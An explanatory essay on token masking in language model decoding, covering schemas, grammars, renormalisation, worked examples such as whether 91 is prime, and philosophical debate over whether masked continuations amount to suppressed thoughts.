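# Token masking in language models: are forbidden continuations suppressed thoughts or thoughts never had?

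## How token masking works

Token masking restricts what a language model can write. A language model is a neural network that produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Before each token, ordinary software outside the network can rule out some candidates, however probable the network made them. Developers use this mainly so that other programs can process a model's replies. A booking program that expects a date and a price in fixed fields will fail if the reply opens with a friendly sentence.

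The token that the software blocks is often the first word of something longer, such as a calculation or an objection, that the model would probably have gone on to write. This raises the question of whether the model had that thought but lost the chance to express it, or never had it. The answer depends a good deal on what the software blocks and when.

### One generation step

Suppose a user has typed a question. Software splits the text into tokens, each of which has a place in a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands of entries or more. The network processes these tokens and outputs one score, called a logit, for every entry in the vocabulary. A standard function, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities that are all positive and add up to one:

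```
p(v) = exp(logit of v) / sum of exp(logit of w) over every token w in the vocabulary
```

The sampler, which is code outside the network, then picks one token. Depending on its settings, it either draws at random in proportion to the probabilities or always takes the most probable token. The software appends the chosen token to the text and runs the network again, repeating until the sampler picks a special token that marks the end. The sampler passes back to the network only the token it picked, without that token's probability or the runners-up.

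To avoid reprocessing the whole text at every step, the software stores intermediate results for earlier tokens in a key-value cache. The network then computes new results only for the newest token and reads the rest from the cache. A token that the sampler does not select never becomes input, so it gets no cache entry of its own.

A mask acts between the logits and the sampler. AWS's *Structured Outputs and Tool Calling*, a guide to running models on Amazon's own chips, describes a typical arrangement in which the computer's main processor works out a bitmask (one yes or no per vocabulary entry) and the software applies it to the logits before sampling. According to a comment in the source code of vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running language models on servers, the settings for structured output do not affect the computation that leads from the input to the network's final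 internal state. So at the first step where a mask forbids something, the network performs the same computation as it would with no mask. The mask can change later computations only by changing the text they start from.

### From a schema to a list of allowed tokens

A fixed list is enough to ban a few words, but enforcing a format is harder because the allowed tokens change as the text grows. The usual format is JSON, a notation in which programs exchange data as named fields inside braces, and the developer describes the wanted fields in a schema. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) gives the example of a schema with a single field, "value", which must hold a number. An opening brace is valid at the start of the reply, but not after the model has written the brace and the first letters of "value". The software therefore has to recalculate the allowed tokens after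 every token.

It begins by translating the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that generates every permitted text and no other. vLLM's *Structured Outputs* gives a small example for database queries. In it, a statement is the word SELECT, a column, the word FROM, a table, the word WHERE and a condition. A column is either "col_1" or "col_2", and the remaining rules break down in the same way until only literal strings are left.

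The software then compiles the grammar into an automaton, an abstract machine that reads a text symbol by symbol and tracks its position in the format. A finite automaton is enough for simple formats. *Thinking Before Constraining* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) gives the textbook definition: a finite set of states, an alphabet, a function that maps a state and a symbol to the next state, a start state, and a set of accepting states in which the text may end. A finite automaton has no memory beyond its current state, so it cannot match brackets nested to arbitrary depth. OpenAI therefore chose context-free grammars, a richer class. These compile into pushdown automata, which add a stack. In the construction in *Attention Meets Reachability* (Alpay and Senturk, 2026), the machine pushes a return address onto the stack whenever one rule calls another, and pops it when the inner part is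 complete.

The software then uses the automaton's current position to work out which tokens are allowed. It checks each token in the vocabulary and allows it if the text so far, with that token added, could still become a permitted text. Grammars are usually written in terms of characters, and one token may cover several characters (a brace and a quotation mark together, for instance), so the check has to follow the automaton through all of them. The token that ends the reply is allowed only when the text is already complete. Alpay and Senturk also prove that two grammars that generate the same texts always allow the same tokens, so the mask depends only on which texts the developer permits, though one grammar may take far more computation than the other.

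Most of the work happens before the model generates its first token, when the schema is compiled into a grammar. OpenAI reported in 2024 that a typical new schema took under ten seconds to process and a complex one up to a minute. Anthropic limits compilation to 180 seconds and keeps compiled grammars for 24 hours after their last use, according to *Structured outputs*, its current guide for Claude models. During generation in vLLM, a state tracker follows the output and updates the mask token by token (Red Hat, 2025).

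### Masking and renormalising

Let p(v) be the probability that the unmasked model gives to token v at some step, and let A be the set of allowed tokens. The masked model uses a new distribution q:

```
q(v) = p(v) / Z    if v is in A
q(v) = 0           if v is not in A

where Z = sum of p(w) over every token w in A
```

Z is the allowed mass, the total probability that the unmasked model gave to the tokens the mask permits. Dividing by Z makes the allowed tokens' probabilities add up to one. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) write the operation this way in *Constrained Decoding*. Alpay and Senturk write it as a change to the logits, in which the software adds zero to the logit of each allowed token and minus infinity to all the others, then applies the softmax. The result is the same because the exponential of minus infinity is zero.

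The mask preserves the relative odds of the permitted tokens, so if one was twice as probable as another before masking, it still is afterwards. When Z is close to 1, the mask changes little because the network had already put nearly all its probability on permitted tokens. When Z is small, the mask removes the tokens that held most of the probability. You can't tell from the finished text which case occurred, because an opening brace looks the same whether Z was 0.99 or 0.05.

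The formula applies to one step at a time. Alpay and Senturk also prove that repeating it over many steps does not in general give the unmasked model's distribution over complete permitted answers.

### An example: is 91 prime?

A user asks a model whether 91 is a prime number. This example uses invented probabilities and treats short phrases as single tokens. Without masking, the model would begin its reply with "Let me check" (0.70), "91" (0.15), "No" (0.10) or an opening brace (0.05). After "Let me check", it would probably try some divisors, write that 7 times 13 is 91, and conclude that the number is not prime.

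The developer, however, has supplied a schema with one field, "prime", whose value must be true or false. The automaton for this schema is a short chain of states that allows, in order, the opening brace, the key "prime" with its colon, either of the two values, the closing brace, and the end of the reply.

| Text so far | Unmasked probabilities (invented) | Allowed tokens | Z | Probabilities after masking |
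|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | "Let me check" 0.70, "91" 0.15, "No" 0.10, brace 0.05 | brace | 0.05 | brace 1.00 |
| brace | key "answer" 0.50, key "prime" 0.30, others 0.20 | key "prime" | 0.30 | key "prime" 1.00 |
| brace and key | true 0.54, false 0.36, others 0.10 | true, false | 0.90 | true 0.60, false 0.40 |

At the first two steps the mask leaves only one candidate, so the network's scores don't affect the output. They matter at the third step, where the mask removes only a tenth of the probability and leaves the odds of "true" to "false" unchanged at three to two. The wrong answer, "true", was therefore already more likely than the right one before the mask was applied. But the mask also prevents the network from writing out 7 times 13, because the permitted text has no room for it, so the network has to choose between "true" and "false" from a text that contains no working.

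A strong current model might put almost all its probability on "false" here without any working. The numbers are invented to represent any question where working would have helped.

How much a mask excludes depends on the schema. Inside a free-text field, nearly every token is allowed. OpenAI's current guide, *Structured outputs*, shows a mathematics tutor whose schema has fields for a list of steps, each with an explanation, and then a final answer. With such a schema, the model could work through 7 times 13 inside the JSON. Field order also matters. In Anthropic's interface, required fields come before optional ones, so if a developer made the working optional and the answer required, the model would write the working too late to affect the answer.

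### Where developers use masking

Token masking is mainly used for structured output, where a developer submits a schema and receives a reply that fits it. OpenAI and Anthropic both offer this and have said that they enforce the schema through constrained decoding. Google's *Structured outputs* describes a similar option for the Gemini models. On vLLM servers, a developer can restrict the output to one of several listed choices, a pattern of characters, a JSON schema, a full grammar, or a schema that applies only between certain tags.

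Token masking is also widely used for tool calls. A tool call is text that a model generates to make another program act, for example to search for flights on a given date, and it fails if it is malformed. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* describes an option that restricts token sampling to inputs that match the tool's schema. According to AWS, vLLM handles tool calls with its existing structured-output system by converting the tools' schemas into constraints.

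Masking works on plain text as well as structured formats. Nguyen and colleagues apply it to plain-text answers in *Constrained Decoding* and call it a general mechanism. The simplest case is a list of banned words. The software sets the logits of the listed tokens to minus infinity at every step, without needing a grammar. This kind of ban is incomplete because most vocabularies offer several ways to spell a word with smaller tokens, and a synonym is usually available.

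The commercial services also make exceptions to their masks that let a model restricted to JSON refuse a request. A Claude model can refuse on safety grounds, and the refusal takes precedence over the schema. OpenAI returns refusals in a separate field of the response. Without such exceptions, masking would exclude a refusal if the schema had no room for one.

Many recent models write a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that the model produces before the answer and can consult while writing it. Developers usually leave this text unmasked. In vLLM, the setting that extends structured output to the reasoning is off by default, and vLLM's *Reasoning Outputs* explains that the software skips the grammar until the token that closes the reasoning section appears. SGLang's *Structured Outputs For Reasoning Models* describes the same option in a rival program. According to NVIDIA's *Reasoning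 Parsing (Dynamo)*, the component that recognises reasoning likewise determines when the grammar starts. In October 2026, the guide that is now Anthropic's *Structured outputs* stated that grammars apply to Claude's direct output and not to its thinking. The version of 1 December omits that sentence but still tells developers to keep reasoning in separate thinking blocks, and warns that a schema field asking for step-by-step reasoning may lead to a refusal.

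With this setup, the model in the example could work through 7 times 13 in its chain of thought, and the mask would apply only to the final line. But the separation is not always complete. Some models have no reasoning section, and users can switch it off in others. vLLM's developers tell users of one family of coding models to turn on masking during reasoning, because structured output may otherwise fail. vLLM can also enforce a thinking budget by forcing the closing token when the reasoning reaches a set number of tokens. The operator can have the software first add a sentence to the chain of thought that the sampler did not choose, such as one announcing that the solution must now follow.

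In *Thinking Before Constraining*, Nguyen and colleagues propose a variant for models without a marked reasoning section. The model writes freely until it produces a trigger token, and the software then imposes the grammar. An opening brace can serve as the trigger, but if the model uses a brace while reasoning, the grammar will cut the reasoning short. One version of the method avoids this by using the end-of-reply token as its only trigger, so the software makes the model add the structured answer when it would otherwise have stopped.

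### Prompting, rejecting and training

There are other ways to get output in a given format, and each leaves the unwanted text in a different condition.

A developer can ask for the format in the prompt. This changes the network's input, so it changes the computation and the logits themselves, but it doesn't guarantee that the output will follow the format. A mask nearly always comes with such a prompt. Anthropic adds a system prompt that explains the expected format, and vLLM's developers recommend describing the schema in the prompt because results are often notably better. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) varied the prompt and the mask separately to measure their effects on accuracy. They left out one combination, a mask with no mention of the format in the prompt, because it produced incoherent output. The example about 91 uses this extreme combination so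 that the mask alone accounts for the change. If the prompt had described the schema, the opening brace might have started at 0.95 instead of 0.05, and the mask would have changed little.

Software can also let the model finish, check the reply, and discard it if it does not fit. In this case the forbidden text exists in full. The model writes that 7 times 13 is 91, and the cache holds entries for every token before a program discards everything and starts again. Developers relied on such retries before masking became a standard service. The example suggests why they wanted something better, since the unmasked model would reach a permitted value with probability 0.05 × 0.30 × 0.90, or 0.0135, and so would need about 74 attempts on average.

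Training changes the network's weights, and therefore the probabilities that any later mask acts on. In 2024, OpenAI trained a version of its GPT-4o model to follow complicated schemas, which brought the model to 93 percent on the company's own benchmark, and added masking to reach 100 percent. A model trained thoroughly enough on this format might open with a brace almost every time, so "Let me check" would have hardly any probability for a mask to remove.

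Masking is peculiar in that the network does assign the forbidden token its probability, and the token never becomes part of the text.

### Suppressed, prevented, or neither

Lee and colleagues describe the assumption behind most structured output like this: "The model thinks the same thoughts; they simply emerge in a valid format." They dispute it using evidence about accuracy. The assumption also requires the thoughts to exist before the words, which the example gives some reason to doubt. When the sampler wrote the brace, the network had already given "Let me check" a probability of 0.70. But neither 7 nor 13 had appeared in the text yet, and a high probability for an opening phrase does not show that the network had found the factors.

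The factors might have been present in the network's internal state before any word appeared, in which case the mask suppressed a thought that had already formed. Or the network might have needed the written steps to find the factors, in which case the mask prevented the thought by blocking a step it depended on. The word "thought" may also be too vague for there to be a fact of the matter in a system that computes partly inside a network and partly through the text it writes.

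## What could count as a thought in a language model

Philosophers and computer scientists use the word "thought" for several different things, and a masked reply contains some of them but not others. A thought could be a stretch of text, a continuation the network gives a high probability, a state inside the network, or something we would attribute to the system on the best interpretation of its behaviour. The sentence "91 is 7 times 13" is a useful test case for all four meanings. The model in the example would probably have written it if the mask had not forced the reply to open with a brace.

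### What the network has computed when the mask acts

At the first step of the reply, the network gives "Let me check" a probability of 0.70 as an opening. It does not score any token that might follow, because it can do that only after the software has added "Let me check" to its input. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, illustrate this with a model asked who directed the film *Fight Club*. The model can score "Fincher" as the next token only once "David" is in its input.

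The probability of a longer continuation is therefore a product, with one factor for each token:

```
P(t1, t2, ..., tn | s) = P(t1 | s) × P(t2 | s, t1) × ... × P(tn | s, t1, ..., t(n-1))
```

Here s is the text so far, and t1 to tn are the tokens of the continuation. When a mask forbids t1, the network has computed the first factor and will not go on to compute the others. In the example, the mask removes one token, "Let me check". It doesn't remove "7 times 13", because the network never got as far as scoring those words in that place. (The token "7" did get a score as a possible opening word, as every token does, but that is a different quantity.)

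The weights determine what the other factors would be, but only in the sense that a pocket calculator determines the product of any two numbers before anyone presses a key. A researcher could find these factors by running the model without the mask. Speculative decoding is a partial exception, because a small draft model generates several tokens ahead and the full network checks them together. The full network could in principle score a few tokens beyond a forbidden one before the software discards them. The network's internal state may also already hold information about words it has not yet scored, which researchers have to test by experiment.

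### Thought as text

The simplest definition of a thought is text that the model generates and can then read back, whether in the reply or in a chain of thought. The idea is at least as old as Plato's *Theaetetus*, in which Socrates defines thought as "the talk which the soul has with itself". *The Talking of the Bot with Itself*, Buckner's essay on language models and inner speech, opens with that passage.

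Buckner also recounts how two psychologists disagreed about young children who talk to themselves. Jean Piaget considered this an immature form of communication that children outgrow, while Lev Vygotsky thought it helped them solve problems. For example, a rhyme about rabbit ears can help a child keep the steps of tying a shoe in order. Vygotsky held that this talk gradually becomes silent and serves a similar purpose in adults. A chain of thought resembles this self-talk because each step the model writes becomes input for the next.

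Buckner proposes that a language model could play the role of inner speech inside a larger system with other modules, such as memory, perception and imagination. Buckner does not hold that a language model's text is its thought, and doubts that a pure language model is the kind of agent that could be intelligent or rational by itself.

By the text definition, the model in the example never had the thought that 91 is 7 times 13, because it never generated those words. If the developer had left a chain of thought unmasked and the model had worked out the factors there, it would have had the thought, even though the schema kept it out of the answer. The model would also have had the thought if it had written it in a finished reply that the software then discarded.

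The comparison with silent speech fails in one respect, because a person who may answer only yes or no can still say "7 times 13" inwardly, while a model without a chain of thought has only one text. The reader sees that text and the network takes it as input, so a token that the mask keeps from the reader is also missing from the network's next input.

One advantage of this definition is that anyone can check it against a transcript. Connecting written steps with thinking also makes sense. In their survey *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) note that a chain of thought lets models solve problems whose steps depend on each other and that a single pass through the network cannot solve. But they also report evidence that the logical validity of the written steps can be surprisingly unrelated to whether the final answer is correct, and that models sometimes do better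 after training on nonsensical steps. Some text that looks like reasoning may therefore contribute nothing to the answer.

The definition also has to specify who wrote the text. An operator can insert a sentence into a chain of thought, and Derek Shiller points out in a post for the research organisation Rethink Priorities that a model processes text it is reading in the same way as text it has just produced. To exclude inserted sentences, the definition must require that the sampler drew the words from the network's own probabilities. This still leaves doubtful cases such as the brace in the example, which the sampler drew from the network's probabilities after the mask had removed every other candidate.

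### Thought as a probable continuation

A thought could instead be any continuation to which the network gives substantial probability, whether or not it appears in the output. Masking would then look like suppression, since "Let me check" had a probability of 0.70 when the mask removed it.

To be usable, the definition should add up the probabilities of all the wordings that express the same content, such as "7 times 13 is 91" and "13 goes into 91 seven times". A threshold on exact wording would exclude nearly everything a model writes at length, because long sentences have tiny probabilities even when the network is confident at every word. Keeling and Street give the example of a sequence of 50 words, each with a probability of 0.8, whose total probability is about 0.000014.

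Suppose that after "Let me check" the model would state the factors, in some wording, nine times out of ten. The probability of reaching them by that route is 0.70 × 0.90, or 0.63, which is substantial, but the network computed only the 0.70. If the definition covers only probabilities the network computed, the mask blocked "Let me check", which contains no arithmetic. If it also covers probabilities that follow from the weights, "91 is 7 times 13" qualifies as a thought, but then the model has thoughts that consist of computations nobody ran.

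The closest published relative of this definition concerns belief. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are language models rational?*, define a model's credence, or degree of belief, in a proposition p. They consider the prompt "Is it the case that p?" and add up the probabilities of all replies that assent, such as "yes" and "sure", and of all replies that dissent:

```
credence(p) = assent(p) / (assent(p) + dissent(p))
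```

The division removes evasive or irrelevant replies from the total. A mask that allows only "true" and "false" performs the same calculation. At the third step of the example, 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.36) gives 0.60, which is roughly what Hofweber and colleagues would call the model's credence that 91 is prime, though their prompt is worded differently. They consider forcing a yes-or-no answer this way, but prefer not to change the model or its input, so that the method applies to any model.

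Measuring a model's credence in "91 is 7 times 13" requires a different prompt, one that supplies the factors. A model could assent to that statement with near certainty and still lean towards "true" when asked whether 91 is prime. A high credence therefore shows how the model would respond if given the factors, but not that the factors played any part in the masked reply.

Keeling and Street doubt that output probabilities reveal credences, because the probabilities attach to tokens and credences attach to propositions. They accept there is a case for ignoring a stray token such as "triangle". But "probably" and "unsure" also express attitudes to the question, and there is no obvious way to combine a probability of 70 percent for "yes" with one of 12 percent for "probably". Hofweber and colleagues leave such words out because they comment on the model's own confidence rather than on p. That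 seems reasonable, but Keeling and Street also point out that models give different probabilities when the same question is worded differently, and leaving those words out doesn't solve that problem.

### A model that prefers "foo" and "bar"

Shiller uses a thought experiment to separate probability from thinking. A model is trained to give the meaningless word "foo" a probability of 75 percent and "bar" 24 percent whenever the current word is a noun, and the reverse whenever it is not. It spreads the remaining 1 percent over the words that would be likely in ordinary language. A sampler always throws out "foo" and "bar", so the resulting text could be nearly identical to a normal model's. Most of the model's computation would presumably concern the ordinary words, since predicting "foo" and "bar" is trivial. Shiller sees no reason to deny this model the kinds of cognition that a normal model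 has.

In this example, the sampler's mask allows continuations with a total probability of 0.01. If the model received the question about 91, "Let me check" would have a probability of 0.007, and discarding "foo" and "bar" would bring it back to 0.70.

So a high probability is not enough to make something a thought, because "foo" at 75 percent is only a habit left by odd training. It is not necessary either, since all of this model's sensible text comes from tokens that share 1 percent of the raw probability. The case also shows that the allowed mass can be small (Z is 0.01 at every step) even when the mask removes nothing of interest.

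The best reply is that only relative probability counts. "Foo" and "bar" express nothing, so a defender of the probability definition can exclude them, as Hofweber and colleagues exclude evasive replies, and compare the remaining tokens. The probability of "Let me check" then returns to 0.70. I think this reply works against the foo-bar case, but it requires a way to tell which tokens express something before looking at their probabilities.

 

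It also gives no reason to dismiss a real masked token, because "Let me check", unlike "foo", does express something.

Relative probability has its own problem, because the ratio between two continuations can reflect how often each kind of author appears in the training data. Shiller illustrates this with politics. A model trained on libertarian texts will reliably continue "taxation is" with "theft", but if the training data also includes a few socialist texts, it may give a smaller probability to "just". Both continuations are meaningful, and the model can predict well without agreeing with either view. It may also need just as much computation for the rarer one. Shiller compares this to predicting what share of students will choose each answer in a multiple-choice test, which is harder than picking the right answer. The 0.54 for "true" in the example could likewise reflect how often people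 mistake 91 for a prime.

Hofweber and colleagues agree that a model trained only to predict text does not generally have beliefs, because its internal states serve to match the data and not to be true. But they think further training that rewards truthful answers can change this, and most chatbots have had some. The ratio of the probabilities of "true" and "false" may then be evidence of what the model takes to be true. Whether it is depends on the function of the states that produce those probabilities, so the probabilities alone are not enough to tell.

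### Thought as an internal state

A third definition of a thought is a state inside the network that carries content and influences what follows. Millière and Buckner write that many theories of representation have converged on two conditions. The state must reliably carry information about what it represents, and the system must use that information. Researchers test the first condition by training a probe, a simple classifier, to detect a feature from the network's activations (the numerical values it computes as it processes text). They test the second by altering the activations and checking whether the output changes accordingly.

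Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, describes an experiment on a network that had learned to play Othello. Using probes, researchers could tell from the network's activity whether a given square held a black tile. When they altered the activity to indicate a white tile, the network made moves that suited a white tile. In this case, at least, a network had an internal state with fairly definite content, and that state affected its output.

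A representation must also be capable of being wrong. Suppose a probe indicated that the network in the example was treating 91 as prime, and shifting this state towards "not prime" changed the answer from "true" to "false". That would be evidence that the network had misrepresented 91, not merely produced a wrong word.

Chalmers distinguishes attitudes that are active at a given time, which a network would encode in its activations, from dispositional ones, which it would encode in its weights. Any capable model can probably complete "7 times 13 is", so it knows the product in the dispositional sense. A mask doesn't change the weights, so it leaves that knowledge intact. Whether the mask suppressed a thought depends on whether the factors were active when the model produced the masked reply.

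The example does not settle this, but its probabilities suggest the answer is no. If an active state had contained the factors of 91 and influenced the answer, "false" should have been more probable than "true". The network might still have represented the factors without using them, but that would meet only one of the two conditions. If a stronger model put nearly all its probability on "false", we still could not tell whether it had found the factors or simply stored the fact that 91 is not prime.

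A stricter criterion is that an internal state could replace the written reasoning. *What Makes a Latent Thought Valid?* (Seddik and Fard, 2026) examines methods that feed a network continuous vectors in place of written steps. In the paper's example, the question is "Is 13 prime, and why?" A vector that replaced the written explanation would leave the probabilities of all later text unchanged, including those of the sentence "Therefore, 13 is prime." Seddik and Fard tested three training-free methods on five models and 23 reasoning tasks, and all three failed this requirement and three others. Methods that involved training were generally better at replacing the text. These vectors are specially constructed, so the results don't directly apply to ordinary states behind a mask, but they suggest caution about assuming that a state with some trace of 7 and 13 could replace writing them down.

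Even a state that passes such tests may be less than a human thought. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein find good evidence that language models have internal representations. But they think it is debatable whether these amount to full beliefs, partly because models' answers change so much with the prompt.

### Rock, paper, scissors

*Why LLMs Cannot Think and How to Fix It* (Jahrens and Martinetz, 2025) proposes a much narrower test for an internal thought. A user asks a chatbot to choose rock, paper or scissors without revealing the choice. The chatbot replies that it has chosen, and the user then asks what it chose. Jahrens and Martinetz argue that if the model had made a choice, it should now give nearly all the probability to one option. If all three remain likely, it hasn't chosen, and the answer will depend on which word is sampled.

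By a thought they mean something hidden inside the model that shifts the probabilities of its next words and that the visible text does not already settle. Their proof that current models have no such thoughts is short. Let X be all the tokens in the input, Y the next output, and State the network's internal state:

```
State = f(X)
I(State; Y | X) = H(Y | X) - H(Y | State, X) = 0
```

H measures uncertainty, and I measures how much knowing the state reduces uncertainty about the output when the input is already known. The input determines the state, so the reduction is zero. With three equally likely options, the uncertainty is about 1.58 bits whether or not one also knows the state.

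Jahrens and Martinetz argue that a choice settled in advance by the sampler's random seed, the number that determines its apparently random draws, is not robust. Changing "what did you choose?" to "what is your choice?" may produce a different answer with the same seed, although the model supposedly chose before either question.

The case shows that a model's statement that it has chosen is poor evidence of a choice. It also shows that a mask could remove an available answer without suppressing a choice. If "rock", "paper" and "scissors" each had a probability of one third and a mask forbade "rock", the other two would each rise to one half, but the model would not have chosen rock before the mask removed it.

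The requirement that the input must not fix a thought is harder to accept. Jahrens and Martinetz include it to separate thoughts from reflexes, biases and character traits. It suits arbitrary choices, such as choosing rock when nothing in the question favours it, but not arithmetic, where a good reasoner's conclusion should depend only on the question. By this definition, a network that worked out 7 times 13 entirely in its activations and used the result to answer "false" would not have had a thought, because the question fixed the result.

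Jahrens and Martinetz add that even if deterministic thoughts counted, training would still prevent the collapse, because it teaches the model to represent the whole population of possible speakers. This is plausible for a game in which people's choices vary, but much less plausible for a question with one right answer, on which most careful writers agree.

They propose to fix this by giving the model a random vector at the start of each conversation and training it to tie its unspoken decisions to that vector. Such a model could choose rock before producing the word, and a mask that forbade "rock" would then suppress that choice. Under their definition, "91 is 7 times 13" is not a thought in an ordinary model, with or without a mask. Under the broader definition, which requires only that the model have the information and use it, experiments would have to settle whether it is a thought.

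### Thought as interpretation

The last definition says that a thought is whatever we would ascribe to the whole agent under the best interpretation of its behaviour. This extends interpretivism, the view that to have a belief is to behave in a way that is best interpreted as having it. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers adapts this view to define quasi-beliefs. A system has a quasi-belief that p if its behaviour can be interpreted, under an appropriate scheme, as that of something that believes p. Chalmers stipulates this definition and leaves open whether language models have real beliefs.

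Quasi-beliefs are not quite thoughts, because a belief can last for years without coming to mind, whereas a thought happens at a particular time. Behaviour is also a better guide to beliefs than to thoughts. Still, the definition gives a fairly clear result for the masked reply. If the sampler picks "true", the natural interpretation is that the agent quasi-believes 91 is prime, and nothing in the reply supports ascribing to it the thought that 91 is 7 times 13. If the sampler picks "false", the reply is equally consistent with an agent that found the factors and one that guessed.

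An interpreter can also consider what the agent would do in other circumstances. Suppose the developer removes the mask and the user asks for an explanation. If the model immediately writes "7 times 13", it is reasonable to say it already quasi-believed this. If it tries 2, 3 and 5 before reaching 7, the better interpretation is that it could have found the factors earlier but had not. The example describes the second case, so by this definition too the model probably did not have the thought when the mask took effect.

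Chalmers identifies the quasi-agent being interpreted with a virtual entity tied to a conversation's memory thread, not with the abstract model or the hardware. A follow-up question in the same conversation therefore tests the same quasi-agent. A new conversation without the mask tests a different quasi-agent running on the same weights, though it is still good evidence about what the first would have done.

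Critics find the standard too easy to meet. In *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, Congdon (2025) observes that ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, could be said to quasi-desire to know more about the person it was talking to. ELIZA and a modern language model seem to Congdon to differ in kind, and Congdon thinks philosophers must eventually decide whether a model has a belief or only a quasi-belief.

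The word "appropriate" in Chalmers's definition also leaves room for disagreement about masks. An interpreter who knows about the mask and regards it as an outside constraint on the agent will give no weight to the opening brace, because the mask required it. But if the mask is part of the agent, the brace is as much the agent's behaviour as the rest of the reply.

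## How a mask redirects whole answers

A mask deletes the answers that the developer has forbidden. It can also change the relative odds of the remaining answers, so that one the model would hardly ever have given becomes the most likely. Within a single step, dividing by Z preserves the relative odds of the allowed tokens. But an answer takes many steps, and the mask may remove far more probability on the way to one answer than to another.

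### Five binary digits

*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) works through a small example in which a model writes strings of five binary digits, and all 32 possible strings are equally likely. A grammar permits 00000 and the 16 strings that begin with 1, but forbids the other 15 that begin with 0.

One way to apply the grammar is to remove the forbidden strings and scale up the probabilities of the rest by the same factor, which statisticians call conditioning. Each of the 17 permitted strings then has a probability of 1/17. A developer could do this by generating strings until one is permitted, which here would take fewer than two attempts on average.

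Masking one digit at a time gives a different result. Both 0 and 1 can begin a permitted string, so the mask removes nothing at the first step and the sampler picks each with probability 1/2. If it picks 0, only one permitted string remains and the mask forces four more zeros, but if it picks 1, the mask removes nothing after that.

| String | Unmasked | Conditioning | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|
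| 00000 | 1/32 | 1/17 | 1/2 |
| each of the 16 that begin with 1 | 1/32 | 1/17 | 1/32 |
| each of the 15 forbidden strings | 1/32 | 0 | 0 |

Together, the forbidden strings had a probability of 15/32. Conditioning shares this among all the permitted strings, whereas masking gives all of it to 00000, the only permitted string that begins with 0. Likewise, when a mask blocks a token in a longer text, its probability goes to permitted texts with the same opening, whether or not they resemble what the model would have written.

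The example comes from *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which also tested it on Mixtral, an open-weight model. When prompted for a binary string ending in 1, Mixtral produced one about 90 percent of the time without a mask. Under this grammar it did so only 30 percent of the time, because it often began with 0, which committed it to 00000.

Alpay and Senturk prove that masking and conditioning agree at a given step exactly when every allowed token has the same chance of leading to a permitted text if the model continues without a mask. In the five-digit case, that chance is 1/16 after a 0 and 1 after a 1. Conditioning weights the two digits by these chances, which gives odds of 1 to 16. Inside a free-text field, nearly any continuation can still end properly, so the chances are similar and masking comes close to conditioning.

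### Why a permitted answer never becomes less likely

In *Constrained Decoding*, Nguyen and colleagues prove a result that seems to contradict all this. Let y be a complete permitted answer with n tokens, and let Z1 to Zn be the allowed masses at the steps that lead to it. The unmasked model's probability for y has one factor per token, and the mask divides each factor by the allowed mass at that step, so:

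```
q(y) = p(y) / (Z1 × Z2 × ... × Zn)
```

Masking never makes a permitted answer less likely. Each allowed mass is at most 1, so their product is also at most 1, and q(y) is at least as large as p(y). If the mask removes any probability along the path to y, q(y) is strictly larger.

The five-digit table is consistent with this. On the path to 00000, the allowed masses are 1, 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 and 1/2. Their product is 1/16, so masking raises the answer's probability from 1/32 to 1/2. On the path to 10110, the allowed masses are all 1, so its probability stays at 1/32, which is little more than half of the 1/17 that conditioning would give. Nguyen and colleagues compare an answer's masked probability with its unmasked probability, while Park and colleagues compare it with the probability that conditioning would give. The first comparison is relevant to a developer who is replacing unchecked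 output with masked output, and the second to one who is replacing a system of checks and retries, since retrying gives 10110 a probability of 1/17.

*AdapTrack* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows both effects in a programming example. A user wants the rank of a matrix, and the model must complete the name of a function in the PyTorch library. The most likely completion is matrix_rank (57.44 percent), which the user's version of PyTorch no longer has. The second most likely is the valid replacement, linalg.matrix_rank (19.21 percent). The function matrix_power, which is valid but useless here because it multiplies a matrix by itself, has 0.20 percent.

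The mask allows the opening token "matrix" because some valid names begin that way. Once the text reads "matrix_", the model gives "rank" a probability of 99.59 percent, but the mask removes it, leaving "power" as the most likely token. As a result, matrix_power rises to 57.70 percent. The right answer also rises, consistent with the theorem, but only to 20.12 percent. Conditioning would have raised it to at least 45 percent, because ruling out matrix_rank alone leaves less than 43 percent of the original probability for all other answers.

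### What the guarantee assumes

The proof holds the prompt fixed, so it doesn't cover the effect of telling the model about the format. It also assumes that the grammar permits the correct answer, which is easy to get wrong. Models often wrap JSON in code-block marks, and Nguyen and colleagues note that a schema which leaves out those marks forbids a reply that many developers would accept. Li and colleagues had a similar problem with a type checker, a program that rejects code with mismatched kinds of data. On one programming benchmark, masking with the checker lowered the success rate of three of their four models when the sampler always took the most likely token. That should be impossible if the mask allows every working program, and they attribute the drop to limitations of the checker.

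The remaining assumption matters most for the question of lost thoughts. Nguyen and colleagues fix the reasoning text in advance and apply the mask only to the answer. If the mask also covers the reasoning, the inequality still holds for each permitted pair of reasoning and answer. But a model can usually reach the right answer through many reasoning texts, and the mask sets the probability of some of them to zero. The total probability of the right answer is a sum over all these texts, so the mask can raise or lower it. The effect ranges from a perfect model, when the mask permits only good reasoning, to a useless one, when it excludes all good reasoning. For the practical cases in between, Nguyen and colleagues call the effect "indeterminate in general".

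When asked about 91, the unmasked model has a probability of 0.05 × 0.30 × 0.36, or 0.0054, of producing the exact reply that sets "prime" to false. (This treats the closing brace and the end of the reply as certain.) With the mask, the probability is 0.40, or 74 times higher. But the unmasked model also has a 0.63 probability of writing "Let me check" and going on to find the factors, after which it would presumably tell the user that 91 is not prime. So the mask makes the correct permitted reply much more likely, but makes the user less likely to learn that 91 is not prime.

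The theorem doesn't capture this loss because it treats a correct answer in the wrong format as incorrect. That is reasonable if the answer goes to a booking program that can't parse a sentence. But it means we can't use the theorem to determine whether a mask has prevented the model from doing some useful thinking.

### How hard a mask pushes

The usual measure of how strongly a mask overrides the network at one step is minus the natural logarithm of Z, in nats. It is 0.02 nats when Z is 0.98 and 3.0 nats when Z is 0.05.

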